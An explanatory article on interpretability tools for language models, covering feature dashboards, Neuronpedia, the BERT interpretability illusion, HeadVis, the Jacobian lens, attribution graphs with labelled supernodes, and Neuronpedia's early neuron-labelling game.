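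*Reveree* also tested whether agents do better when they keep a written list that separates established facts from open hypotheses, a distinction that a function name alone does not show. On the harder puzzles, solve rates with the list rose from 48 to 55 per cent for Opus 4.7 and from 28 to 31 per cent for Codex, but fell from 39 to 34 per cent for GPT-5 and from 34 to 27 per cent for GPT-5.4. Each difference amounts to only a few puzzles, and nothing forced the agents to keep the list up to date. The list was not used after the run ended, so the test could not show whether it would have helped another agent or a person continue the work.

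## What does a feature dashboard show, and how did it take that form?

A feature dashboard is a page that shows the label of a neural network feature next to a sample of results from running text through the model. When an assistant names a function read_file, an analyst can open the function and see whether it reads files, but a feature has no code to open. Someone has to run text through the model to find out what the feature responds to, and the dashboard saves readers most of this work.

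### From image neurons to text features

The earliest of these tools covered image classifiers. OpenAI released Microscope in April 2020 with pictures for every significant neuron in nine vision models. According to InfoQ (2020), it combined images generated to show what each neuron responds to, real images that strongly activated the neuron, and plots of its response to families of synthetic images. The generated images help distinguish what a neuron detects from what usually appears nearby. If the photographs that most strongly activate a neuron all show cars on roads, the generated image may contain wheels but no road.

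OpenAI's announcement of Microscope gives the example of a researcher who claims that unit 4c:447 of the model InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector, 4b:373, with a window detector, 4b:237. Readers who wanted to check this could already make pictures of the units with free software, but covering a whole model could take hundreds of GPU hours. Microscope cut the wait to see a unit's pictures from minutes to seconds. It also gave each unit its own link. InceptionV1 has five versions, and the link let two people discussing 4c:447 know they meant the same unit in the same version.

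Generating text that excites a neuron is harder than generating an image, because a program can change a pixel slightly but not a word, so tools for language models have relied mostly on real passages. In May 2023, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues released a viewer for the 307,200 neurons of OpenAI's GPT-2 XL with their paper *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. GPT-4 had written a label for each neuron and scored how well the label accounted for the neuron's behaviour. Visitors could now check a proposed label instead of guessing one from pictures. More than 1,000 labels scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI considered most of those neurons not very interesting.

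Anthropic moved from neurons to features five months later. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and published a browser covering 90 dictionaries. They mostly discuss A/1, a dictionary with 4,096 features. Each feature's page shows texts that activate it, the output tokens it makes more or less likely, and how the model's predictions change without it. A second view shows every feature active on each token of 25 passages, and a map places similar features close together.

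Other researchers could browse Anthropic's feature pages but could not make them for their own models until Callum McDougall wrote sae_vis, an open-source library that recreates them. The announcement post, *SAE-VIS*, describes the feature page and a second view in which users enter a prompt and get a list of the features that score highest on it. A researcher at Google DeepMind commented that the library had saved the team there from writing its own.

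McDougall no longer actively maintains sae_vis. The package page, *sae-vis*, refers users to SAELens, a larger library that uses a copy of the sae_vis code. Decode Research's *SAEDashboard* (2024) also builds on sae_vis and can produce dashboards in bulk, including the data for Neuronpedia's pages. Neuronpedia calls the result an "Anthropic-style dashboard" and now uses this layout, which was designed for a one-layer model, to show features from models with billions of parameters.

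### What each panel can test

Neuronpedia has a page for feature 26625, which GPT-4o mini labelled "technical descriptions of user interfaces and their functionalities". A reader could check this label using the panels of a typical dashboard, as follows.

| Panel | What it shows | Supports the label if | Counts against it if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top activations | The passages where the feature is most active | They describe menus, buttons and screens | They cover unrelated subjects |
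| Histogram and density | How strongly and how often the feature is active | It is active about as often as the topic comes up | It is active far more often than that |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Output tokens the feature makes more or less likely | They include words such as "click" | They have nothing to do with interfaces |
| Similar features | Features with the closest directions | They concern software | They have other subjects, or one fits the label better |
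| Live test | The feature's activity on text the reader types | It is active on a new description of a screen | It is inactive there, or active on a recipe |
| Steering | What the model writes when the reader strengthens the feature | The text turns to interfaces | The text changes in some other way |

Feature 26625 has a density of 0.041 per cent, which means it is active on about one token in 2,400. The dashboard uses 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, roughly 3.1 million tokens, so the feature was probably active on about 1,300 of them. A density this low rules out a very broad label such as "English prose", but many narrow topics occur about that often.

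The promoted tokens are more informative. They include "typical", "example", "sample", and a Chinese character and a Turkish word that both mean "example". None of the ten tokens listed relates to interfaces. Perhaps the feature is active where a text is about to give an example, and technical descriptions contain many examples. A reader could test this by typing a sentence from a cookbook that leads up to an example. If the feature is active there, the label is too narrow.

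Lists of promoted tokens can also make a feature's effect look larger than it is. Bricken and colleagues point out that the effects may be too small to matter. The feature might also be active only where other features make those tokens extremely unlikely. Steering can help settle this because it shows how the model's output actually changes. In the opposite test, called ablation, researchers set the feature to zero and check which predictions get worse.

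Some feature pages give a reader almost nothing to check the label against. Feature 104216 on Neuronpedia has the label "phrases related to website features and user engagement", but the page lists no known activations. The promoted tokens include "IRT", "797" and "Href", which share no obvious meaning. The label is worded as confidently as any other, but a reader would have to start with the live test to check it.

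### Reading one feature

Bricken and colleagues give a much fuller interpretation of feature A/1/3450. Its strongest examples are in Arabic script but include Farsi and Urdu, so the feature seems to respond to the script rather than the Arabic language, although "Arabic text" is a natural first guess.

The researchers scored each token by how likely it was to be Arabic script, then divided the activation histogram by that score. Arabic script makes up 0.13 per cent of the training tokens but 81 per cent of the tokens on which the feature is active. That share rises to 98 per cent when the activation is above 5 and falls to 25 per cent when the feature is barely active. Even 25 per cent is nearly 200 times the share in the training tokens, so the weak activations are not just noise, although most of them are on tokens that aren't Arabic script.

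The feature mainly promotes tokens that are Arabic characters or pieces of them. When the researchers set the feature to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic tokens and, in one example, better at predicting a full stop. They also gave the model the numbers 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value while the model continued the text, and the results fitted the label.

So far, every panel supports the label "Arabic script", but in a random sample of text, the feature was inactive on five examples of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the". The view that shows all the features active on a passage helps to explain why, because another feature, A/1/3134, is active in exactly those places. Similarly, when the model splits one Arabic character into two tokens, A/1/3399 is active on the first token, and the feature itself, A/1/3450, is usually active only on the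 last. A better label would be "Arabic script, except 'al-' and the first part of a split character".

A list of top activations could not have led to this correction, because it leaves out the places where the feature is inactive. Such a list can show that Arabic is usually present when the feature is active (specificity), but not that the feature is usually active when Arabic is present (sensitivity). To check sensitivity, a reader has to start with Arabic text and look for places where the feature is inactive. On a Neuronpedia page, the reader can do this by typing Arabic into the live test.

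The researchers say they chose the Arabic feature partly because it was unusually easy to check. A short program can recognise Arabic characters and count how often they coincide with the feature over millions of tokens. The researchers note that such a program would be difficult to write for, say, text about fantasy games.

### When the strongest examples mislead

A list of top examples can suggest a clear concept that does not hold for other text. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, found this in BERT, an earlier language model from Google. They looked for the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in the last layer. Among questions from the website Quora, the top sentences asked about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things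 out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Someone who saw only one of these lists could have confidently given the neuron a label that did not fit the other two.

To find out how common this was, the researchers showed sets of ten sentences to pairs of annotators, who did not know whether a set came from the top of a neuron's range or was chosen at random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets from neurons, compared with 14 per cent of the random sets. However, they also found patterns in 82 per cent of the sets from the top of random directions, which there was no reason to think were meaningful. A consistent set of top examples is therefore weak evidence that a direction represents a concept.

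The researchers counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four collections of text. It's unclear how much evidence supports this average, because their results divide 25 neurons among the four collections, and they may have examined only a few neurons in more than one collection.

They offer three explanations. Each collection occupies its own region of BERT's internal space, so the sentences furthest along a direction differ between collections. Within a region, similar sentences are close together, so the ten furthest along almost any direction tend to have something in common. The annotators probably also imagined some patterns, since the most generous annotator reported nearly three times as many per direction as the strictest.

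Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several datasets. Pooling the datasets would not be enough. When they compared the top ten activations from two datasets, the ranges overlapped only 38 per cent of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one dataset outranked every top sentence from the other. A top-ten list for the pooled data would then include only the first dataset's pattern and miss the other, which appears at lower activations.

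Anthropic's browser shows examples from lower levels of activation as well as the highest. If the same concept appears at every level, a reader can trust the label more. If it appears only at the highest levels, the reader should narrow the label or look for a second meaning. Several datasets are still needed, because a sample can't show how a feature behaves on kinds of text missing from that sample.

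Someone who looks only at neurons' top examples can also miss a concept altogether if the neurons respond to it weakly. When Bricken and colleagues searched the top 20 examples of each neuron in their small model for Arabic script, they found just one. The neuron whose activity best matched the Arabic feature responded to a mixture of languages, and Arabic made up a very small part of its activity.

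In a one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output is roughly proportional to its activation, so exceptions to the feature's label matter less when the activation is weak. Bricken and colleagues therefore weight the histogram by activation level, which shows that most of the Arabic feature's total activation comes from Arabic text. They acknowledge that the argument is weaker for larger models, where a feature's effect passes through many more layers.

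The BERT study looked at neurons and random directions using one summary of each sentence. Features from a sparse autoencoder may be less prone to the illusion, because training favours directions that match recurring patterns, but their labels can still be affected by it. For example, one of the labelling methods Neuronpedia describes, *np_max-act-logits*, gives a language model the text around the feature's strongest activations and the ten tokens it promotes most, so the label doesn't account for what the feature does at weaker activations.

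### Attention heads and the Jacobian lens

In 2026, Anthropic released two tools that display other parts of a model. One displays attention heads, which move information between tokens. For each token, a head assigns a weight to the tokens up to that point and passes on more information from those with higher weights. A head is harder to display than a feature because its activity connects pairs of tokens.

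*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive viewer for these connections. Readers choose a head from a scatter plot, browse passages that activate it, and hover over a token to see which others the head connects it to. They can also break a connection down into the features that contributed to it.

The researchers used HeadVis on a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier work had linked to tracking the width of a line of text. In a broader sample, the head also connected the parts of long words and years, such as the "1" and "776" that make up 1776 in the model's input. The breakdown into features suggested that the head did this for all years from 1000 to 1999. When the researchers tested each year in a fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only up to 1986.

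A second head seemed to connect places and people. In one passage, it connected the basketball team name "Knicks" to the player Jason Kidd but did not connect "Nets" to him, even though he is better known as a Net, so it was not matching teams with their own players. When the researchers tested their own sentences, the head seemed to pick out the item that did not belong. They then generated 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one city was foreign. In 98 per cent of them, the head connected the country more strongly to the foreign city than to any other.

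That is strong evidence about sentences of this kind, but when the researchers returned to ordinary passages, many did not fit, and they concluded they had found only part of what the head does. In both cases they corrected their first guess after trying new text, as happened with the Arabic feature. But the code Anthropic released for HeadVis does not let users enter their own sequences, so it lacks the function that was most useful for explaining the second head.

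The Jacobian lens does not need a dictionary or any labels. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, designed it to show which words a model's internal state is disposed to produce, even if the model never writes them. For each layer, they measured how small changes in the activations affect the final layer, at the same token and later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix, J. To read a list of activations, h, from that layer, the lens computes:

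lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J · h))

Here J · h estimates what the activations would contribute to the final layer, and "norm" rescales the result as the model does. W converts the rescaled result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into proportions that add up to one. The reading consists of the highest-scoring tokens.

The viewer shows these readings in a grid of token positions and layers, with the top token in each cell. Readers can pin a word to see how highly it ranks throughout the grid. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the readings included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. This supports the hypothesis that the model was tracking its progress. The version on Neuronpedia allows a stronger test, in which readers swap one concept for another inside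 the model and see whether the output changes.

The lens can find only concepts that the vocabulary represents with a single token, although the researchers describe extensions for longer phrases. Its readings are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. It computes a new list of words for each prompt, so nobody has to maintain labels, but later readers have no lasting record to build on.

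### Which tools let readers add notes?

In a reverse-engineering suite, an analyst can name parts of the program in the same view that displays it. Most interpretability tools let users view features, search them and share links, but their published descriptions don't include a way to add notes.

| Tool | What it displays | Can readers annotate it? | Availability in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microscope (2020) | Neurons in vision models | None described | Announcement online; the viewer may not be |
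| Neuron viewer (2023) | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | None described | Paper online; the viewer may not be |
| Anthropic's browser (2023) | Features of a one-layer model | None described | The paper still links to it |
| sae_vis (2024) | Features of a user's own model | None described | Can be installed, but not actively maintained |
| SAEDashboard (2024) | Features of a user's own model | None described | Can be installed |
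| Neuronpedia's feature pages | Features from many public dictionaries | Labels, votes, comments and lists | Online |
| HeadVis (2026) | Attention heads | None described | Online, from Anthropic and Neuronpedia |
| Jacobian lens (2026) | Words linked to a model's activations | None described | Online, from Anthropic and Neuronpedia |

Neuronpedia has become the main host for the newer tools. In *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, Lin and Chanin (2026) count more than 36,000 attention heads from 37 models on the site. Each head has its own link, as each neuron did in Microscope. Anthropic describes its HeadVis code in *headvis* as an unmaintained reference implementation, so researchers who extend it will have to maintain their own copies.

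Labels on Neuronpedia can also help people find features, because the site's search compares queries with their text. But a new label does not change the passages and promoted tokens shown as evidence on the page, so a mistaken label does less harm than a mistaken function name such as read_file.

A correct label also does less to clarify other features. If a researcher works out that A/1/3134 responds to "al-", the evidence on the page for A/1/3450, the Arabic feature, doesn't change. The next reader will notice the same gaps there and have to explain them again, unless somebody has added a comment to that page.

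## How do researchers label and share circuits?

A feature's label describes one part of a model, but a model's answer usually depends on many features influencing each other. Researchers call a group of features that work together a circuit. An analyst studying a binary can follow cross-references between functions because the calls are in the file. Features have no ready-made list of connections, so researchers calculate the connections for one prompt at a time and draw them as an attribution graph. They then name the parts of the graph, much as an analyst names functions in a decompiled program.

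### How a graph is made

Each layer of a language model has attention heads and an MLP, which contains the neurons and processes each token separately. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activations at one point in the model. A transcoder is similar but imitates the MLP's calculation, using a few active features to predict the MLP's output from its input. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) used transcoders to trace circuits through MLPs in GPT-2 Small.

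*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of all later layers. Replacing the neurons with these features gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, the replacement on its own predicted the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore copy the original's attention weights and add an error node wherever the two models differ on that prompt. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but it may not use the same steps.

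The nodes of the graph are the prompt's tokens, the features active at each token, the errors and the likeliest next tokens. An edge shows how much one node adds to another:

contribution = activation of the source × weight of the connection

Suppose a feature for Dallas has an activation of 6 and connects to a feature for Texas with a weight of 0.5. It contributes 6 × 0.5 = 3 to the Texas feature's input. If the only other contribution is −1, from another feature, the total input is 2, and the Texas feature becomes active if 2 is above its threshold.

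Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so software removes the nodes with the least influence on the output, including indirect influence through other nodes. Ameisen and colleagues show the effect of this pruning on the graph for one prompt, which the model completes with an acronym. Completeness here is the share of the input to the important nodes that the graph still explains.

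| Pruning threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

### From raw nodes to a labelled diagram

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Its introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital, or it might have stored a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

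The analyst opens the pruned graph in a viewer, where clicking on a node shows its connections and its feature's dashboard. Starting from "Austin", the analyst can follow the strongest edges backwards and pin the nodes that seem to matter, which collects them in a smaller graph. The analyst then reads the dashboards and groups related nodes under a shared name, forming a "supernode".

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) describes some features that are active on almost the same prompt in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The last column shows how an analyst might group them.

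| What the dashboard shows | Possible supernode |
|---|---|
| Active on "Dallas" and local names such as "Dallas Morning News" | Dallas |
| Active on "Texas" and places in Texas; promotes "Texas" and "TX" | Texas |
| Active on small words before place names; promotes capitals such as "Beijing" | Say a capital |
| Active on "capital" in texts about finance | Capital, or none |
| Active on the names of states; promotes "governor" | Texas, or none |

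The first three features are easy to judge, but the analyst has to decide whether the finance and governor features belong in the diagram. The word "capital" activates the finance feature, but the feature's meaning is wrong for this prompt. The governor feature responds to states but promotes a word unrelated to the answer.

In Haiku's graph, the main supernodes connect like this:

`Dallas → Texas → say Austin → "Austin"`

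`capital → say a capital → say Austin → "Austin"`

The full diagram also has shortcuts. "Texas", "say a capital" and some of the Dallas features promote "Austin" directly. The diagram therefore suggests that the model both reasons in two steps and uses a direct association.

### Testing the diagram

The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the diagram on the original model. They inhibited each supernode by setting its features to a negative multiple of their normal values. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but left "say a capital" almost unchanged. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and left "Texas" almost unchanged. Both results match the two paths in the diagram.

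For a stronger test, the researchers made a second graph with Oakland in place of Dallas and took its California features. If the model used "Texas" as an intermediate step in the first run, replacing the Texas features with the California ones should change its answer to Sacramento, California's capital, and it did. *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) reports similar tests in Neuronpedia's public viewer.

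| Test | Change | Answer instead of "Austin" |
|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Inhibit "Dallas" | Other state capitals |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Inhibit "say a capital" | Words that are not capitals |
| Lindsey and colleagues | Replace "Texas" with California features | Sacramento |
| Lin | Inhibit "capital" | Texas |
| Lin | Inhibit "Texas" | Albany, the capital of New York |
| Lin | Add a California feature | Sacramento |

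These results are good evidence for the "Texas" step. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before they measured the effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit. But the tests are much coarser than the graph because they change whole supernodes at once. Ameisen and colleagues also typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. Some internal effects follow automatically from the way the researchers intervene, so Lindsey and colleagues give most weight to changes in the model's output.

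### What a supernode's name covers

The name of a supernode (a group of features) only needs to fit one prompt, whereas a function name such as read_file should be accurate for every call. When Ameisen and colleagues studied how the model abbreviates "The National Digital Analytics Group" to NDAG, they found three features that respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. They put all three in one group because only the word's first letter matters for this prompt, though the differences might matter in others.

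They also grouped features with mixed meanings if one was relevant. Their supernode for Michael Jordan includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. One of the Texas features in the Dallas graph responds to Texan law and government. This detail is irrelevant when the question is about a capital, but it could be central in another prompt. Anyone who copied the name "Texas" onto that feature's permanent page would lose it.

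Grouping also compensates for dictionaries that divide a concept too finely. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active in all of them. An analyst can still write "say 'during'" on each graph, but the label will refer to different features each time.

Labels for individual features can also be wrong. In a study of addition, the researchers thought one feature represented "the sum ends in 5" because of the text that followed it in the examples. When they plotted its activity on every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. A feature for "the sum ends in 5" would also respond to 7 + 8. They could correct the label because they could list all 10,000 problems, but nobody can list every example of a concept such as refusal.

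### How long does it take, and do analysts agree?

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, a trained person can spot key mechanisms within ten minutes and usually has the overall picture in one to two hours, not counting further tests. If failures take as long as successes, each satisfying account takes four to eight hours on average. The success rate and the times are the researchers' impressions rather than measurements, and what counts as "satisfying" depends on who is judging. The researchers also built the tools, so newcomers would probably be slower.

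Researchers don't know whether two analysts would group the features in the same graph the same way. Ameisen and colleagues did not measure how coherent their supernodes were and left readers to judge. Patel and colleagues compared human groups with machine-made ones but had only one human version of each graph. Some disagreement seems likely, given choices like how to group the finance and governor features. Ameisen and colleagues also say that they group features differently depending on the claim they want to make, so two people with different questions could both be right. A simple study would give several people the same pruned graph and the same question, then count how often they put the same pairs of features together.

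### The public explorer

Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* announced on 29 May 2025 that anyone could now make these graphs. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme, wrote the software library, *circuit-tracer*. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, built a website for it where users could enter a prompt, generate a graph for Gemma-2-2B, annotate it and share it. People can also install *circuit-tracer* on their own computers, and it has the same viewer that Anthropic's researchers used.

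At first, users needed the library to test a graph by changing feature values. In August 2025 Lin added these tests to the website, so an analyst can now name a supernode and inhibit it in the same place, much like using a debugger built into a disassembler. The site also gained a larger model, Qwen3-4B, but at first limited its prompts to 64 tokens and did not offer tests for it.

The explorer saves enough of an analyst's work that other people can reuse it. Circuit-tracer's developers annotated 15 graphs by hand and put them on Neuronpedia. A year later, Patel and colleagues used the groups in those graphs as the human standard for judging groups made by a machine. Another outside tool, circuit-motifs, can load any graph in Neuronpedia's format.

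Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Lin's describes a way to edit another person's graph, copy it with its history, or mark a grouping as disputed. Someone who disagrees can generate a new graph from the same prompt and label it differently, but nothing connects the two records. IDA Teams, by contrast, would show two analysts that they had given the same function different names. The announcements also don't mention storing test results alongside the groups, so a reader might see a supernode called "Texas" without learning whether anyone had tested it by inhibiting it.

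### Replications, and what the graphs leave out

In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind published a joint report. *The Circuits Research Landscape* counts more than 7,000 graphs that users had generated on Neuronpedia by then, but does not report how many had labels. Several groups had rebuilt the method and reproduced many of the original findings on smaller models. For example, Gemma-2-2B, like the original model, activates "Texas" features before "say Austin" features and has direct shortcuts from Dallas.

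Some replications differed from earlier work on the same behaviour. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Its graph contained many narrow features, such as one that is active only when the starting year ends in a number close to 11, and differed somewhat from the circuit other researchers had found by other methods. On addition, separate work suggests that models arrange numbers along a helix, but the graphs show only a collection of lookup tables. The joint report attributes this to transcoders, which can "shatter" geometric structure into separate features, so even a well-labelled graph can reflect the tool as well as the model.

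The original graphs also don't show why attention goes where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph shows that the model answered "B" because of a feature active after "(B)", but it leaves out the more interesting step of how the model identified 1945 as correct. That step happens through attention, which the method copies from the original model without explaining it. Ameisen and colleagues found many cases in which this omission made the graph essentially useless.

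By April 2026, the research group OpenMOSS had extended the method to attention. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that Neuronpedia could generate graphs that include attention for Qwen3-1.7B, with the Dallas prompt as the example. Triangles represent attention features and circles represent transcoder features. Selecting a triangle shows which pairs of features cause it to attend from one token to another. Including attention fills the most serious gap in the earlier graphs, but analysts now have to interpret two kinds of nodes, each with its own dashboards. The announcement gives no estimate of how many more prompts the new graphs explain.

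### Can software do the grouping?

Ameisen and colleagues tried grouping features automatically by the similarity of their directions or connections, but no single method produced all the groups they needed. More recently, Arora and colleagues built ADAG, a tool that clusters neurons with similar attribution profiles. In *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) write a few extra prompts about the relevant concepts and use fixed rules to group features by how they respond to those prompts.

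Patel and colleagues chose a simpler approach. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the tokens the feature promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, adds the rest in batches, and makes a final pass to merge or remove groups. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with around 585 features.

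They compared the results with the 15 hand-annotated graphs in two tests. Both tests used a description of each feature group written by a language model. In the first, a model had to pick the group's feature from ten feature descriptions. In the second, it had to pick which five of ten passages activate the group's features.

| Grouping | Right feature | Right passages | Features grouped per graph |
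|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 66.6% | 81.8% | 33.7 |
| Automatic, 50 most influential features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 26.9 |
| Automatic, whole graph | 93.4% | 83.2% | 207.5 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | Not given |

Patel and colleagues conclude that the automatic groups are at least as interpretable as the human ones. The passage test suggests that the two are equally interpretable. The feature test probably favors the automatic groups, because GPT-5 mini formed them by comparing descriptions and the test consists of matching descriptions. A person may have grouped features by their connections, which the descriptions omit. The test also draws its wrong options from features left out of every group. People grouped only about 34 features per graph, so a wrong option could easily be another Texas feature that the annotator had left out.

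The researchers then made graphs for 100 prompts like the Dallas one, half about US states and half about countries. In 97 graphs, the software produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country. It missed the relevant features in two others, and the last graph contained none. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely and amplifying them made it more likely, so the sensibly named groups also affect the model's output.

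Results for addition were much worse. Across roughly 200 problems, only 12 of 1,885 supernodes had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most names referred to a digit or symbol in the problem, or indicated only that the model was about to produce a number. Yet in a sample of 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87 per cent on the feature test and 70 per cent on the passage test. As Patel and colleagues acknowledge, the scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it helps to explain the answer. The software does not use each feature's layer, token position or connections, all of which human analysts use. A stronger model than GPT-5 mini might write better names, but it would still need that information.

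Automatic labels may be good enough for choosing which graphs a person should read. Patel and colleagues labelled 1,000 graphs of sentences from Wikipedia, had GPT-5.4 rate how interesting they were, and read the top ten. They considered two worth reporting. In one, the model was about to complete "the highway begins to follow the North" with "Fork", and features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water. They suggest the model was planning to name a river but report no intervention to test this.

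### One prompt at a time

The joint report compares attribution graphs to execution traces, records of what a program did on one run. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but not how it adds numbers in general. An analyst who watches a binary run once in a debugger can go back to the code to see what it would do with other inputs. For a neural network, the labelled graph is often the only readable account, and researchers have to make a new one for each prompt.

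Collecting many labelled graphs is not enough to show whether a mechanism applies across prompts, because the same supernode name can refer to different features in different graphs. Ameisen and colleagues say that grouping features by hand makes this harder to study. The joint report lists merging graphs as an open problem.

One alternative is to look at the connections that stay the same for every prompt. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* had already separated circuits into parts that depend on the input and parts that do not. The difficulty is interference. With millions of features sharing the same activations, two features can have a strong connection even if they are never active together, so the connection has no effect in practice. Ameisen and colleagues correct for this by adjusting each weight:

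adjusted weight = weight × average activation of the source while the target is active

The average counts moments when the target is strongly active more heavily. A weight of 0.8 between features that are never active together becomes zero, while a weight of 0.2 becomes 1 if the source's average activation is 5. For a feature that promotes the names of games, this removed many unrelated connections and left more that made sense. But the correction handles inhibition badly. If one feature reliably switches another off, the two are rarely active together, so the formula hides an important connection.

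The clearest account that holds across prompts is again for addition. Ameisen and colleagues examined the fixed connections between features active on at least ten of the 10,000 two-number problems, and found that most were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" both feed features that promote numbers ending in 5. This describes a method the model uses for many sums, so a later reader could apply it to a problem that nobody has graphed. The approach depends on a subject small enough for researchers to test every case.

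The 100 capital-city prompts come close to giving a general account of a less tidy subject, since nearly all their graphs contain the same kind of intermediate step. Patel and colleagues counted these steps by searching the supernode names for the state or country they expected. The search missed a match between "Portuguese" and "Portugal" and wrongly accepted "University of Budapest" as a match for "University", so they had to correct the results by hand. Combining graphs labelled by different people, on subjects without a list of expected answers, would be considerably harder.

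## What has community annotation of public feature dictionaries produced?

Neuronpedia, the website where people share attribution graphs, began in the summer of 2023 as an attempt to have volunteers label neurons. Its founder, Johnny Lin, wanted to build a Wikipedia for neurons, written by people playing a game that needed no technical knowledge. Visitors can still write labels, but language models have probably written nearly all of those now on the site. Researchers now contribute mostly dictionaries and code.

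### The neuron-labelling game

The game started with layer 6 of GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019 with 3,072 neurons in each layer. Players saw one neuron at a time as a puzzle, with the passages that activated it most strongly as clues. They voted for an existing label or wrote a new one. A language model then used each new label to predict the neuron's activity, and software scored the label by comparing the prediction with the real activity. Each score cost about 24 cents, which Lin paid himself, so he limited players to three new labels a day at first and later to ten.

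Players of the Neuronpedia game had written more than 3,000 labels by the time Lin opened version 1.0 to the public. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) reports a total of over 10,000 labels, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's.

This shows that volunteers could write labels that did well on the test, but it is weaker evidence that they understood the neurons better than GPT-4 did. Players could read the existing labels first, skip neurons that confused them, and resubmit until their wording scored well. In the comments on Neuronpedia, one player said they had replaced a slightly better answer because it had not registered as beating GPT.

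The scoring also had a flaw that Lin acknowledged. If a neuron is most active on "cat" in "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the best label is "cat with a colour before it", but the scorer often gave a higher score to "the word 'cat'". Players who wanted points therefore had a reason to write the less accurate label. Several complained that GPT's wrong answer had outscored a correct one.

Lin had built a second mode for checking whether labels were accurate, and players had verified more than 2,000 labels by the public release. He had not yet found time to include their verdicts in the scores.

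### What players objected to

Some early votes were accidental because clicking an existing label cast a vote for it and moved the player to the next neuron. At least two people discovered this only after doing it. Lin added a warning before a player's first vote and explained how to withdraw a vote. Players had cast only about 500 votes by the public release, so a few accidental ones could easily have decided which label had the most votes for a particular neuron.

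Other players worried that reading someone else's answer first would bias their own. One avoided looking at the suggestions until he had formed an opinion. Lin showed the suggestions early to limit duplicates, because near-identical labels can split the vote. If three people vote for "banana", three for "bananas" and four for "cherry", then "cherry" wins although six of the ten voters chose a form of "banana".

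Lin suggested that software could recognise a near-duplicate label and count it as a vote for the existing one. The game could then also have hidden labels until the player had written one. Two people who reach the same label independently provide much better evidence for it than two who have read it on the screen.

Players also had no good way to report that a neuron made no sense. One researcher asked for a button to mark a neuron as a "polysemantic mess", and another player wanted to vote that none of the existing labels fitted. Lin agreed that this information was useful and that skipping a neuron did not record it.

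The most fundamental objection was that neurons might be the wrong thing to label. Two neurons can be active on similar passages but pass different information to later layers, so a list of passages would not distinguish them. Lin had already listed this as a way the project could fail. He later added about 3,000 directions from sparse autoencoders to the game.

### From game to host

Lin closed the game in early 2024, at the suggestion of Joseph Bloom, a researcher who had trained sparse autoencoders on GPT-2 Small. Lin explains that the game served only one part of one research question. Researchers who trained dictionaries had a more general problem, because making and storing dashboards and running the model for visitors took a lot of engineering. Neuronpedia began to do this work for them, and in March 2024 it added an API that gives other software access to its data.

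For a while, Lin did all the coding, design and maintenance himself, working more than 70 hours a week, according to his Manifund funding appeal, *Platform for interpretability researchers, especially those creating/using Sparse Autoencoders*.

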